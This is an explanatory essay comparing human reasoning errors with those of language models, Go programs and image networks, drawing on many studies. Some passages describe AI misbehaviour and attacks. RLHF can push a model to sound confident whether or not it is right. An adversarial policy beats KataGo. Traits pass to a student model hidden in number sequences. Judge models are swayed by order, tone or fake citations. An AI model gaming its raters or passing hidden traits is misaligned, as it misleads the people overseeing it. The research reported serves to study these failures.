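Questions about real people gave a similar result. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, so Berglund and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and found the same imbalance.

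GPT-4 does not have this difficulty when the fact is in the prompt. If it is given the sentence "A is B" and asked about B, it answers correctly, because it can refer back to the sentence while it produces a reply. A fact learned in training is stored only as small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model has to retrieve it using whatever cue the question provides.

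Berglund and colleagues suggest a cause. Training on the Tereshkova sentence adjusts the weights so that "the first woman to travel to space" becomes more probable after her name, but it doesn't reward the model for making her name more probable after the description. Studies of how models recall facts fit this account. They suggest that a model stores a fact under its subject, much as a French–English dictionary lists words under the French. People have a milder form of the problem, such as finding the alphabet harder to recite backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the models' 0%.

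A learner has good reason not to reverse sentences automatically, because most sentences of the form "A is B" don't work backwards. "Rex is a dog" doesn't mean that a dog is Rex, and a model that reversed everything it read would learn many falsehoods like Imai's "all animals are dogs". But this doesn't justify the models' failure, because the invented descriptions were meant to fit only one person, as words like "the director of" make plain. The models failed equally on these reversible sentences, so they hadn't worked out which sentences could be reversed. Even "Rex is a dog" should make Rex a slightly more likely answer when someone asks for the name of a dog, but the models showed no detectable increase.

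All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. Asking a newer model about Mary Lee Pfeiffer wouldn't show whether it can reverse a fact, since its training data may well include the paper, which states the answer in both orders. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, could also find the answer without reversing the stored fact, by listing actors and recalling each one's mother until it reached Pfeiffer. A fair test would be to train a current model on invented facts stated in one order, then ask about them in the other order without letting it write anything before its answer.

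### What monkeys and models have in common

Monkeys and these models both learned one direction well and the other badly or not at all. This counts against the idea that any limited learner would make symmetry inferences. Learning that A leads to B doesn't automatically teach a learner that B leads to A, so people who infer the reverse must be adding something to what they learned.

Baboons and GPT-3 probably fail to reverse a learned association for different reasons, so their shared failure doesn't show that the human habit of adding the reverse link comes from the brain. The baboons' choices showed a trace of the reverse link, and seeing a shape in an unfamiliar place may have put them off. GPT-3 showed no trace, probably because its training rewards predicting in one direction. The language models had read far more language than any child hears, including many names and descriptions in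 both orders, and still didn't reverse the facts they had stored. Reading language is evidently not enough to create the habit in a learner of that kind, though hearing it might be enough for an infant, who also sees the things being named.

The reversal curse also does not prevent a model from affirming the consequent. When someone gives a model the wet-street argument, the prompt contains both the conditional and the statement that the street is wet, and even the models of 2023 could reverse a sentence in their prompt.

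## Whether language models err as people do

Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? About 60% of people wrongly say that it does. John could have a queen and Bill a jack, while Sally has a king and Mary has no ace.

The philosopher Philipp Koralus and the linguist Salvador Mascarenhas explain this mistake with the erotetic theory of reasoning, which they proposed in 2013. ("Erotetic" means "to do with questions".) On their theory, people treat the first sentence as a question with two possible answers, one about Mary and one about John, and the next sentence as a clue to which is right. Sally's king matches the king in Mary's half of the first sentence and nothing in John's half, so people drop John's half and keep only Mary's, in which Mary has an ace.

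Sally having a king doesn't rule out the possibility involving John, but dropping possibilities leaves a reasoner with fewer to track. The reasoner can correct the mistake by asking further questions, such as what Mary would hold if John had the queen. Koralus has proved that a reasoner who asks enough of these questions will meet the usual norms of rationality. On this theory, then, fallacies occur when a reasoner asks too few questions. Any limited reasoner might do that, though the habit of keeping whichever possibility best matches the latest sentence could still be specific to humans.

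The order of the premises should matter too, although it makes no difference in logic. If people hear about Sally's king first, they have no possibilities yet for it to eliminate, so the fallacy should be less tempting.

### The alchemist's problem

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether language models make the mistakes that this theory predicts for people. Their group at Oxford, which includes Koralus, has written a program that works out the conclusions the theory predicts people will draw. They used it to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, and gave them unfamiliar settings so that models couldn't have seen them before. In one, an alchemist knows that either cosmic dust transmutes and vital mercury bends time, or cosmic dust grants immortality and vital mercury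 affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that cosmic dust grants immortality. It doesn't follow that vital mercury affects spirits, because the dust might both transmute and grant immortality while the mercury only bends time, but the theory predicts that people will conclude it does. The researchers asked the models what followed and told them that the answer might be nothing.

The 38 models gave logically correct answers 40.6% of the time on average, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. The researchers compared the models' strength using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Higher-rated models were no more accurate on these problems (the correlation was almost exactly zero), but a larger share of their wrong answers were the fallacies that the theory predicts (a correlation of 0.36).

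The trend is modest. A correlation of 0.36 means that a model's rank in the ratings accounts for only about 13% of the variation in its rank on the share of predicted fallacies. The trend also concerns only the mix of errors. Richardson and colleagues found no reliable sign that stronger models committed more of these fallacies per problem, so the result doesn't show that models become more prone to human fallacies as they improve. Chatbot Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of a model's strength, because people may prefer models that reason as they do. But the trend didn't depend entirely on popularity. Among the 19 models with estimates of the computation used in training, the share of predicted fallacies had a correlation of 0.49 with that amount.

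Reversing the order of the premises helped the models, as it helps people, turning between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies into correct answers. Some of those answers might have changed on a second try anyway, but the drop in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. But the order effect may have a different cause in models than in people. Most language models process text so that each word can draw only on the words before it. According to Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, this design can make a model sensitive to order regardless of its training data.

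The models date from early 2025 or before, and the reasoning models among them could write at most 2,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering. That is a tight limit for a problem with several "or"s in it, so current models with a higher limit might do much better. The study also compared the models with a theory of how people reason, not with people answering the same 383 problems.

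### Wrong answers rewritten as programs

People and models have both attempted the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because the solver fills in the whole answer square by square, a wrong answer can reveal much about the rule the solver was using.

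LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to recover those rules. For each puzzle, they started with a short program that carries out the correct rule and had a language model propose changes to a few lines. They ran the altered programs and kept any that reproduced a particular wrong answer. After excluding apparent misclicks, they could explain 49% of people's wrong answers and between 52% and 63% of those from each model they tested.

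In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer came from a program that made the rightmost shape red. That program fits the first two examples, where the odd one out happens to be on the right, but not the third.

Many of the human errors resembled this one. On the puzzles for which a person had written the correct program, the programs behind people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. Part of this difference came from the method, which can shorten a program but never lengthen it. When LeGris and colleagues checked this by running the same procedure on correct answers, the programs were only 5% shorter. About 23% of the errors they could explain followed a rule that fitted at least one of the examples. The largest group, 45%, used the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity.

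The models' errors showed the same three signs. LeGris and colleagues tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. The table compares the length of the programs behind each model's errors with that of the programs behind correct answers.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Error programs shorter by | Errors from the wrong feature |
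|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% |

People solved about 60% of the puzzles at the first attempt. When GPT-OSS-120B did less reasoning, its wrong rules became simpler, and fewer of them fitted any of the examples. This is better evidence about the effects of limited reasoning than a comparison between two models would be, because only the effort differed. It is also what we would expect from a limited reasoner that settles for the first rule that seems good enough. The rule lengths come from 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models had made mistakes, so the trend toward simpler rules isn't just due to the high-effort version failing only on the hardest puzzles.

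People and models still found different puzzles hard. Across puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, whereas the correlation between models was 0.49 to 0.82. If people and models were simply running out of time or memory on the same kind of search, we would expect their success rates to be more strongly correlated.

People's and models' errors were sometimes hard to tell apart. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to guess from a program whether a person or a model had made the error. Each classifier's score was how often it ranked a model's error as more machine-like than a person's error on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, where it was less accurate than people. For the two versions that were more accurate than people, the scores were 0.57 to 0.63,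 which wasn't reliably better than guessing. The errors differed in small ways. Models more often inserted a bit of arithmetic, such as doubling a number, and people more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring.

This resemblance may be weaker than it looks. The method finds only errors a few edits away from the correct rule, so the errors it can explain will look somewhat alike, and it couldn't explain about half of all the errors. The more accurate models also made fewer errors for a classifier to learn from, and two open-weight models are a small sample. The most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, which leaves few errors to compare with people's.

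### Believable conclusions

Belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, was among the first human errors that researchers looked for in language models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that Lampinen and colleagues found effects of this kind in syllogisms and in Wason's selection task. It also describes a multiple-choice test by Bertolazzi and colleagues in which models favoured plausible conclusions whether or not these followed from the premises.

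A model could make this error for a different reason than people, who seem to make it because they stop checking an argument once they like its conclusion. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and in most text the sentence after "therefore" is more often true than false. A model that had learned only this would not examine the premises before accepting the argument that some addictive things are not cigarettes.

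*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who looked inside language models and found that they learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on the subject matter. But these are entangled with what the models know about the world, which can distort the result.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a contest in which systems judged 960 syllogisms, half of them with believable conclusions, and lost points if believability swayed their judgments. The UFAL-CUNI team had a language model translate each argument into logical notation, then used a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of whether it is believable.

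### Anchors, sunk costs and the word "no"

Researchers have also given models the standard problems about judgement and choice. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that 45 models, tested for eight biases, gave biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time, and that larger models generally did better. Such rates show that a bias is common, but not whether more thinking would remove it.

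In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) varied how much seven models thought when answering 30 questions about business decisions. The models answered each question in a neutral version and in a version designed to trigger one of six biases. To trigger anchoring, for example, a researcher can ask whether you intend to spend more than 74% of a budget on something before asking how much you will spend. Only anchoring affected the models in the same direction as it affects people. Four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in every model, although with five questions for each bias, only the reversal of the framing effect was statistically reliable. One of the four was the sunk cost fallacy, where models that read about an earlier commitment tended to move away from it.

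The reversals are a reason not to treat a model as an average of the people it learned from. Human writing contains many examples of the sunk cost fallacy, but also many textbooks and business articles that warn against it. A model that has learned these warnings may overapply them.

More thinking didn't reliably reduce any of this, which seems to conflict with the ARC results. One difference is that ARC puzzles come with examples, so a solver who keeps thinking can discover that a rule is wrong, whereas nothing in a question about a budget shows that 74% has raised the answer. The models also didn't think for long. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 could use up to 8,192 tokens but used about 620, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the allowance. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested it, but five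 is too few to be confident in the result.

Language models show a bias in moral dilemmas that people appear not to have. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 Americans. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. This exaggerates omission bias, the human tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action. But the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, even though it is incoherent to say "no" both to doing something and to refraining from it. The wording changed people's decisions much less.

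A model that tends to answer "no" could be favouring the word itself, the option's position or the act of rejecting something. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these by independently varying the question, the order of the options and their labels in 1.35 million trials with ten newer models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, had the largest apparent bias, at 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Of this, 0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and 0.21 a bias towards the second option. Hardly any preference for rejecting remained when the options had neutral labels. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42.

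An apparent moral bias can be mostly a reaction to how the answer options are presented. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about their moral views could not be upheld. Huang is more hopeful, having found that the decisions models stated in their own words generally agreed with the ratings they gave on a numerical scale.

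### Before and after a model learns to chat

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Later training turns the base model into a chat model, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes it towards answers that people rate highly. The model may copy a bias from human writing during pretraining, or pick one up from the raters' preferences during RLHF.

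In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions, so pretraining mattered more. Both groupings were loose, though. On a standard measure of how well items fall into groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of two other models.

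Other comparisons point to the later stage of training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a remark from the user that the answer must be C. They counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the one the cue suggested. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B did so about 5,950 times and the base version 11 times. Three other model families showed a similar gap. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, whose base version switched more often than its chat version. This might be because its developers had used chat models to produce some of its pretraining text.

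Cheung and colleagues' last study is consistent with this. According to Dolan, the chat version of Llama 3.1 favoured inaction and the answer "no", but the base version and a version trained further on data from psychology experiments favoured neither. Maximilian Maier, a co-author, blames the effort to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a chatbot should.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. Itzhak and colleagues asked which stage of training best predicts a finished model's pattern of biases, while the others asked whether bias was present before later training. For belief bias on valid arguments, both of Itzhak and colleagues' base models scored close to zero. After further training, T5 scored 0.50 in the human direction and OLMo 0.32 in the opposite direction, and most versions of each model kept that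 direction when trained on the other model's instructions. Pretraining may set a tendency that appears only once the model has learned to answer questions. All these experiments used fairly small models, and Gupta and colleagues did not let theirs reason before answering, so the balance between pretraining and later training could differ in current systems.

### Two witnesses who have talked

When a language model makes the same mistake as people, it may only be copying them. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data. If so, the shared mistake is not independent evidence that other kinds of mind would make it.

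Bayes' theorem shows how much exposure to human reasoning can weaken the evidence from a machine's errors. Suppose we think an error is equally likely to come from the human brain or from limits that every reasoner has. If it comes from limits that every reasoner has, a machine has a 90% chance of making it. If it comes from the human brain, a machine that had never met human reasoning would have only a 10% chance of making it, but one that had read millions of human arguments might have an 80% chance of picking it up. Seeing the first machine make the error would raise the probability that it comes from universal limits from 50% to 90%, while seeing the second make it would raise that probability only to 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

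With the same invented numbers, we learn more when a language model *doesn't* make a human error. The probability that the error comes from the human brain then rises from 50% to 67% (0.2 ÷ 0.3). The reversal curse is a case of this sort. The inference still isn't safe, because developers may have trained the error out of the model, or the model may have learned to recognise the textbook question.

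The confound is a serious problem for the 38-model test. Richardson and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have learned from more examples of fallacious human reasoning, or that RLHF may have made models reason more alike. Because the problems about alchemists were new, models could not have remembered the answers, but they could still have learned the habit of making these fallacies. The share of predicted fallacies could therefore be growing because better models are better at imitating people, or because human shortcuts are good ones that any capable reasoner would find.

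In the ARC experiment with reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B had the same training at every setting, so its training text can't by itself explain why its rules became simpler when it reasoned less. The text could still explain which simple rules it fell back on. A model trained on human writing might run short of time for reasons that apply to any reasoner, and then guess as a person would.

A cleaner test would use a machine that learned to reason without human examples, perhaps from randomly generated puzzles or by acting in a simulated world. Even training the same language model on different bodies of human text was too expensive for Itzhak and colleagues. A machine trained without human text also couldn't read the question about Mary's ace, so experimenters would have to pose it another way and would face the same difficulties they have had with pigeons.

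## What sways machines but not people

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than the best human players, yet it loses to a plan that wouldn't fool an amateur. It can't have copied this weakness from human text, because it learned by playing against itself. Its designer did give it a few aids, such as a marker for stones that a well-known tactic can capture.

### A trap for Go programs

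In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that played only against KataGo, a Go program. The attacker could look up how KataGo would respond in any position, and it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play well. It first learned to get KataGo to end the game early while behind on points. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained the attacker again, it learned to make KataGo lose a large ring-shaped group of stones.

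The attacker won all 1,048 games against a KataGo that moved without looking ahead. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. Against the original KataGo, without the added rule, the attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions a move. Yet most amateurs beat the attacker, even though KataGo beats professionals. Human experts have also learned the plan and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several of the best programs.

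KataGo examined far more positions than any person could, so too little thinking time can't be the main explanation for its weakness. The weakness more likely comes from its training, because a program that only plays itself will seldom meet a plan that loses to ordinary good play. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, since the weakness remained after KataGo's developer added such positions to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. Another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, which had more defensive training and was examining about 65,000 positions a move. KataGo seems to have become harder to trap without learning what all such traps have in common, whereas an amateur can count the empty points around a ring of stones of any size or shape.

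### Patterns that people don't notice

A neural network that labels photographs can recognise an elephant, then call it a clock after someone changes the pixels so slightly that people still see an ordinary elephant. Researchers call such pictures adversarial images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks respond to real patterns that people miss, so the mistake need not mean that the network never recognised the elephant.

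They define a feature as any number that one can calculate from an image, such as how furry it looks. Suppose the label y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and f(x) is the value of the feature for image x. Then

usefulness of a feature = average of y × f(x)

A useful feature is *robust* if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

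Suppose a network labels a photograph by adding the scores of two features, choosing "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. In one photograph of a dog, the animal's shape scores 2 and a faint texture scores 3, so the total is 5. A slight change to the pixels can't alter the shape, but it might change the texture's score from 3 to −3. The total is then −1, and the network labels the photograph "cat".

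To test whether such textures carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new label for each photograph, changed the pixels slightly until a standard network gave that label, and filed the picture under it. To a person, the resulting collection is full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled "cat". The researchers trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. In a second version, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would then get nearly every test photograph wrong.

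The table gives the percentage of test photographs that the networks labelled correctly, for two standard collections of images.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so guessing would score 10%. With random labels, a little of the score may come from visible features that the alterations strengthened. But visible features can't explain the scores under the fixed rule, where they pointed to the wrong answer. The networks had evidently learned to recognise cats from faint patterns in pictures of other things.

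This also explains why a picture made to fool one network often fools others, because networks trained separately on similar photographs tend to learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by another network's adversarial images.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network is reasoning like someone who infers rain from a wet street that somebody has hosed down to mislead people. Not every adversarial image works this way, because Preetum Nakkiran has built some whose patterns teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a harder test, whether a network can learn a good general way of representing images from these patterns alone, and argues that it can't. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the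 Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects the dispute with the old problem of which past regularities we should expect to continue. A pattern that predicts the labels of new photographs is arguably one of those regularities, even if we can't see it.

### How much of this people share

People may not be completely immune. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed pairs of pictures to 389 people. Each pair was made from a single photograph, such as one of an omelette, with one picture altered to make networks lean towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People then said which looked more like a cat, with no time limit.

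The smallest alteration changed each pixel by at most 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People gave the answer it favoured 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that wasn't used to make the pictures gave that answer 85.3% of the time. These rates would result if people picked up the pattern on 4% of trials, the network picked it up on about 71%, and both guessed on the rest. Larger alterations affected people more, but people still rarely mislabelled an altered picture when they saw it on its own.

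Earlier studies conflicted on whether people respond to adversarial images as networks do. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could reliably anticipate a machine's labels for pictures ranging from television static to photographs. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people often made educated guesses from colours and other superficial features, and that agreement with the machine fell nearly to chance when the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. Such guesses are a weaker explanation for Veerabadran and colleagues' results, because people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks.

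So people and networks may both respond to these patterns, but to very different degrees. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. One is that the networks learn only to label still pictures, whereas people use vision to do many things in a three-dimensional world. They cite evidence that networks trained on several tasks at once are harder to fool, which again suggests that training partly explains the difference.

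### A liking for cats, passed on in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. A model called the teacher gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and then writes sequences of numbers. The experimenters remove anything that refers to cats and train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the teacher's answers. They then ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" A person could read the same numbers without guessing that the teacher had been told it loves cats.

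In this experiment, the student starts as the same model as the teacher, and that may be essential. If the instruction about cats changes the teacher's inner workings in a way that slightly affects which numbers it writes, training an identical model to write those numbers may change it in the same way. A differently built model, or a person, could learn to produce the same numbers in a way that has nothing to do with cats.

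*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) followed eleven small models as they learned to predict text. As the models got better at passing on a liking for dogs, their choice of first number as teachers became less varied. This fits the idea that the numbers carry a statistical trace of the trait, though it doesn't show that the trace is enough to pass the trait on. The trace may also be imprecise, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to name the teacher's favourite or something related to it.

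Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of weights added to the model. The steering vector experiments also used LoRA. If this explanation is right, the effect may have more to do with one training method than with language models in general.

### Judges that prefer the second answer

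Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested what sways these judges besides answer quality. They took pairs in which one answer was known to be better and changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers. They compared two models released by 2024 with five from 2026. They also tested eight *decision models*, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most of these are language models retrained for the purpose.

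The table shows how many verdicts in 100 changed, after subtracting those that changed when the researchers just asked the same question again.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 models | Eight decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Claiming that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
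| Adding an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Rewriting one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |

Order can affect people's reasoning too, as in the problem about Mary's ace. The instructions told every judge to ignore the order. The 2026 models that write out their verdicts have nearly lost their order bias, but the decision models still have it.

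Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did. GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoured padded answers, but the five 2026 models marked them down. But in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), some models that judge answers about images strongly favoured wordy ones.

Invented references swayed both people and models in a 2024 study that Lukassen and colleagues mention. The 2026 models instead judged answers with such references less favourably. That might be good judgement, because the citations were fake and some were implausible, such as one that had Nelson Mandela commenting on a question about a bird leaving its nest. A test with real citations would show whether the models distrust references in general.

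Being told that most others hold a view can embarrass people into agreeing, but a model has no obvious reason to be embarrassed. The language model Qwen3.8-27B changed only 6 verdicts in 100 after such a claim, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. All three started from the same human text, so that text alone can't explain the difference. The cause could be the retraining that produced the decision models, or the fact that they give a verdict without first writing an explanation.

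Tone had the largest effect. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 models also chose it less often. Human examiners might also mark down a maths solution written in an angry tone, and the rewriting may have made the answers less clear. People would need to judge the same answers to show how far this reaction is specific to models.

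*MM-JudgeBias* found that model judges tend to favour their own writing, but a judge's own answers may sometimes really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that separate bias from real quality by using tasks with checkable answers, and cites work that links the preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. In Mercier's experiments, people's preference for their own reasons seemed to depend on recognising them as their own. Model judges usually see only "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", so if they favour their own answers, they must be responding to the text. Labels may also matter, as the title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) indicates.

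### Talking a model out of the right answer

In another of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo replaced the reasoning in the better of two answers with nonsense but kept the correct result. One of these solutions found the price of a magazine by dividing by a number of unicorn horns. A good judge should then switch to the other answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to switch in 35 cases out of 100, and the 2026 models in 2 to 10. People also overlook bad reasoning for conclusions they believe, but the faults in the syllogisms about cigarettes were much harder to spot than this kind of nonsense.

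Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tried to talk models out of correct answers. They first asked a factual question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. If the model answered correctly (oxygen), they stated a false answer (silicon) without any support, and excluded the case if the model accepted it. Otherwise they presented up to three fallacious arguments for the false answer, such as that sand is mostly silicon dioxide, so the crust must be mostly silicon. They repeated the question after each argument.

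The table shows how often four of the models held out against all three arguments on one set of questions.

| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 14.9% | 42.2% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 69.6% | 19.3% | 81.1% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 70.9% | 65.3% | 39.2% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.4% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 96.7% |

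The two Llama models were most easily swayed by equivocation (shifts in a word's meaning), and GPT-4 by appeals to authority. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more resistant to most of the fallacies, by 7 to 13 percentage points, but slightly less resistant to appeals to authority. So even language models differ in which arguments persuade them. These models are all old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

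It's also unclear how much of the effect came from the fallacies. The arguments contained invented facts that supported the false answer, and a listener who believes those facts may be right to reconsider. To isolate the effect of the fallacies, the researchers would have needed to compare these arguments with ones that used the same invented facts without the fallacy.

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023), an earlier experiment, did compare fallacious arguments with logical ones. A model debated a series of claims with GPT-4, three times each. Fallacious arguments persuaded GPT-4 all three times on 56% of the claims, and logical arguments did so on 37%. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 17% and 10%. Shen and colleagues object that the topics, such as whether the school day should be longer, had no right answer, so a change of mind needn't have been a mistake. But the comparison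 suggests that fallacies made the arguments more persuasive to these models. Neither study tested the same arguments on people.

### Persuasion or only causation

In Yudkowsky's example, a little grey man at a transistor changes a mind's answer, but nobody would say he had persuaded it. Persuasion works through what something means to the listener, or at least through what the listener takes it as evidence for, so an objection to the evidence should weaken the effect. If a judge prefers an answer because 90% of people supposedly do, learning that nobody held a poll should weaken that preference.

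The order of two answers isn't usually evidence of anything, so its effect on a judge looks more like the grey man's. Decision models kept this bias after being told to ignore it, which points the same way, though not conclusively. People still see an optical illusion after someone explains it, but they can stop believing what they see.

Training on numbers also causes the student to like cats without persuading it. The numbers give no reason to like cats, so an objector would have nothing to refute. Weight adjustment isn't what distinguishes this case, since training on a good textbook also adjusts weights. But a textbook on cats contains information that the student could use to answer questions about them.

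KataGo's defeat is closer to deception, because the attacker's moves lead it to misjudge the position, much as a feint misleads a human opponent. Adversarial images are harder to classify, because the network can't describe what it detected or consider an objection. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right, the faint texture that makes the network label an image "cat" was good evidence of cats in its training photographs. Adding that texture to a picture of a dog is then more like forging evidence than tampering with a transistor.

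## How people judge reasoning written by AI systems

Developers train most chat models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. If an unsound argument convinces those people, training can teach the model to write similar arguments. The model could then learn fallacies that no one meant to teach it.

### How ratings become training

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

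1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model stands in for the raters because asking people about every answer would take too long. A common formula links its scores to their choices:

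P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is A's score minus B's, and e is about 2.718. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one in the same tone 73% of the time, and a confident version of an answer over a hesitant version 62% of the time. By the formula, being correct adds 1 point to an answer's score and sounding confident adds half a point. A model can earn the half point even when it can't work out the correct answer, so training pushes it to sound confident. Training also pushes it toward any other feature that raters mistake for quality.

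Relying on a model's tone may have been sensible before the training, if the model sounded confident mostly when it was right. Once it sounds confident about everything, its tone is no longer evidence that it is right.

### More approval without more correct answers

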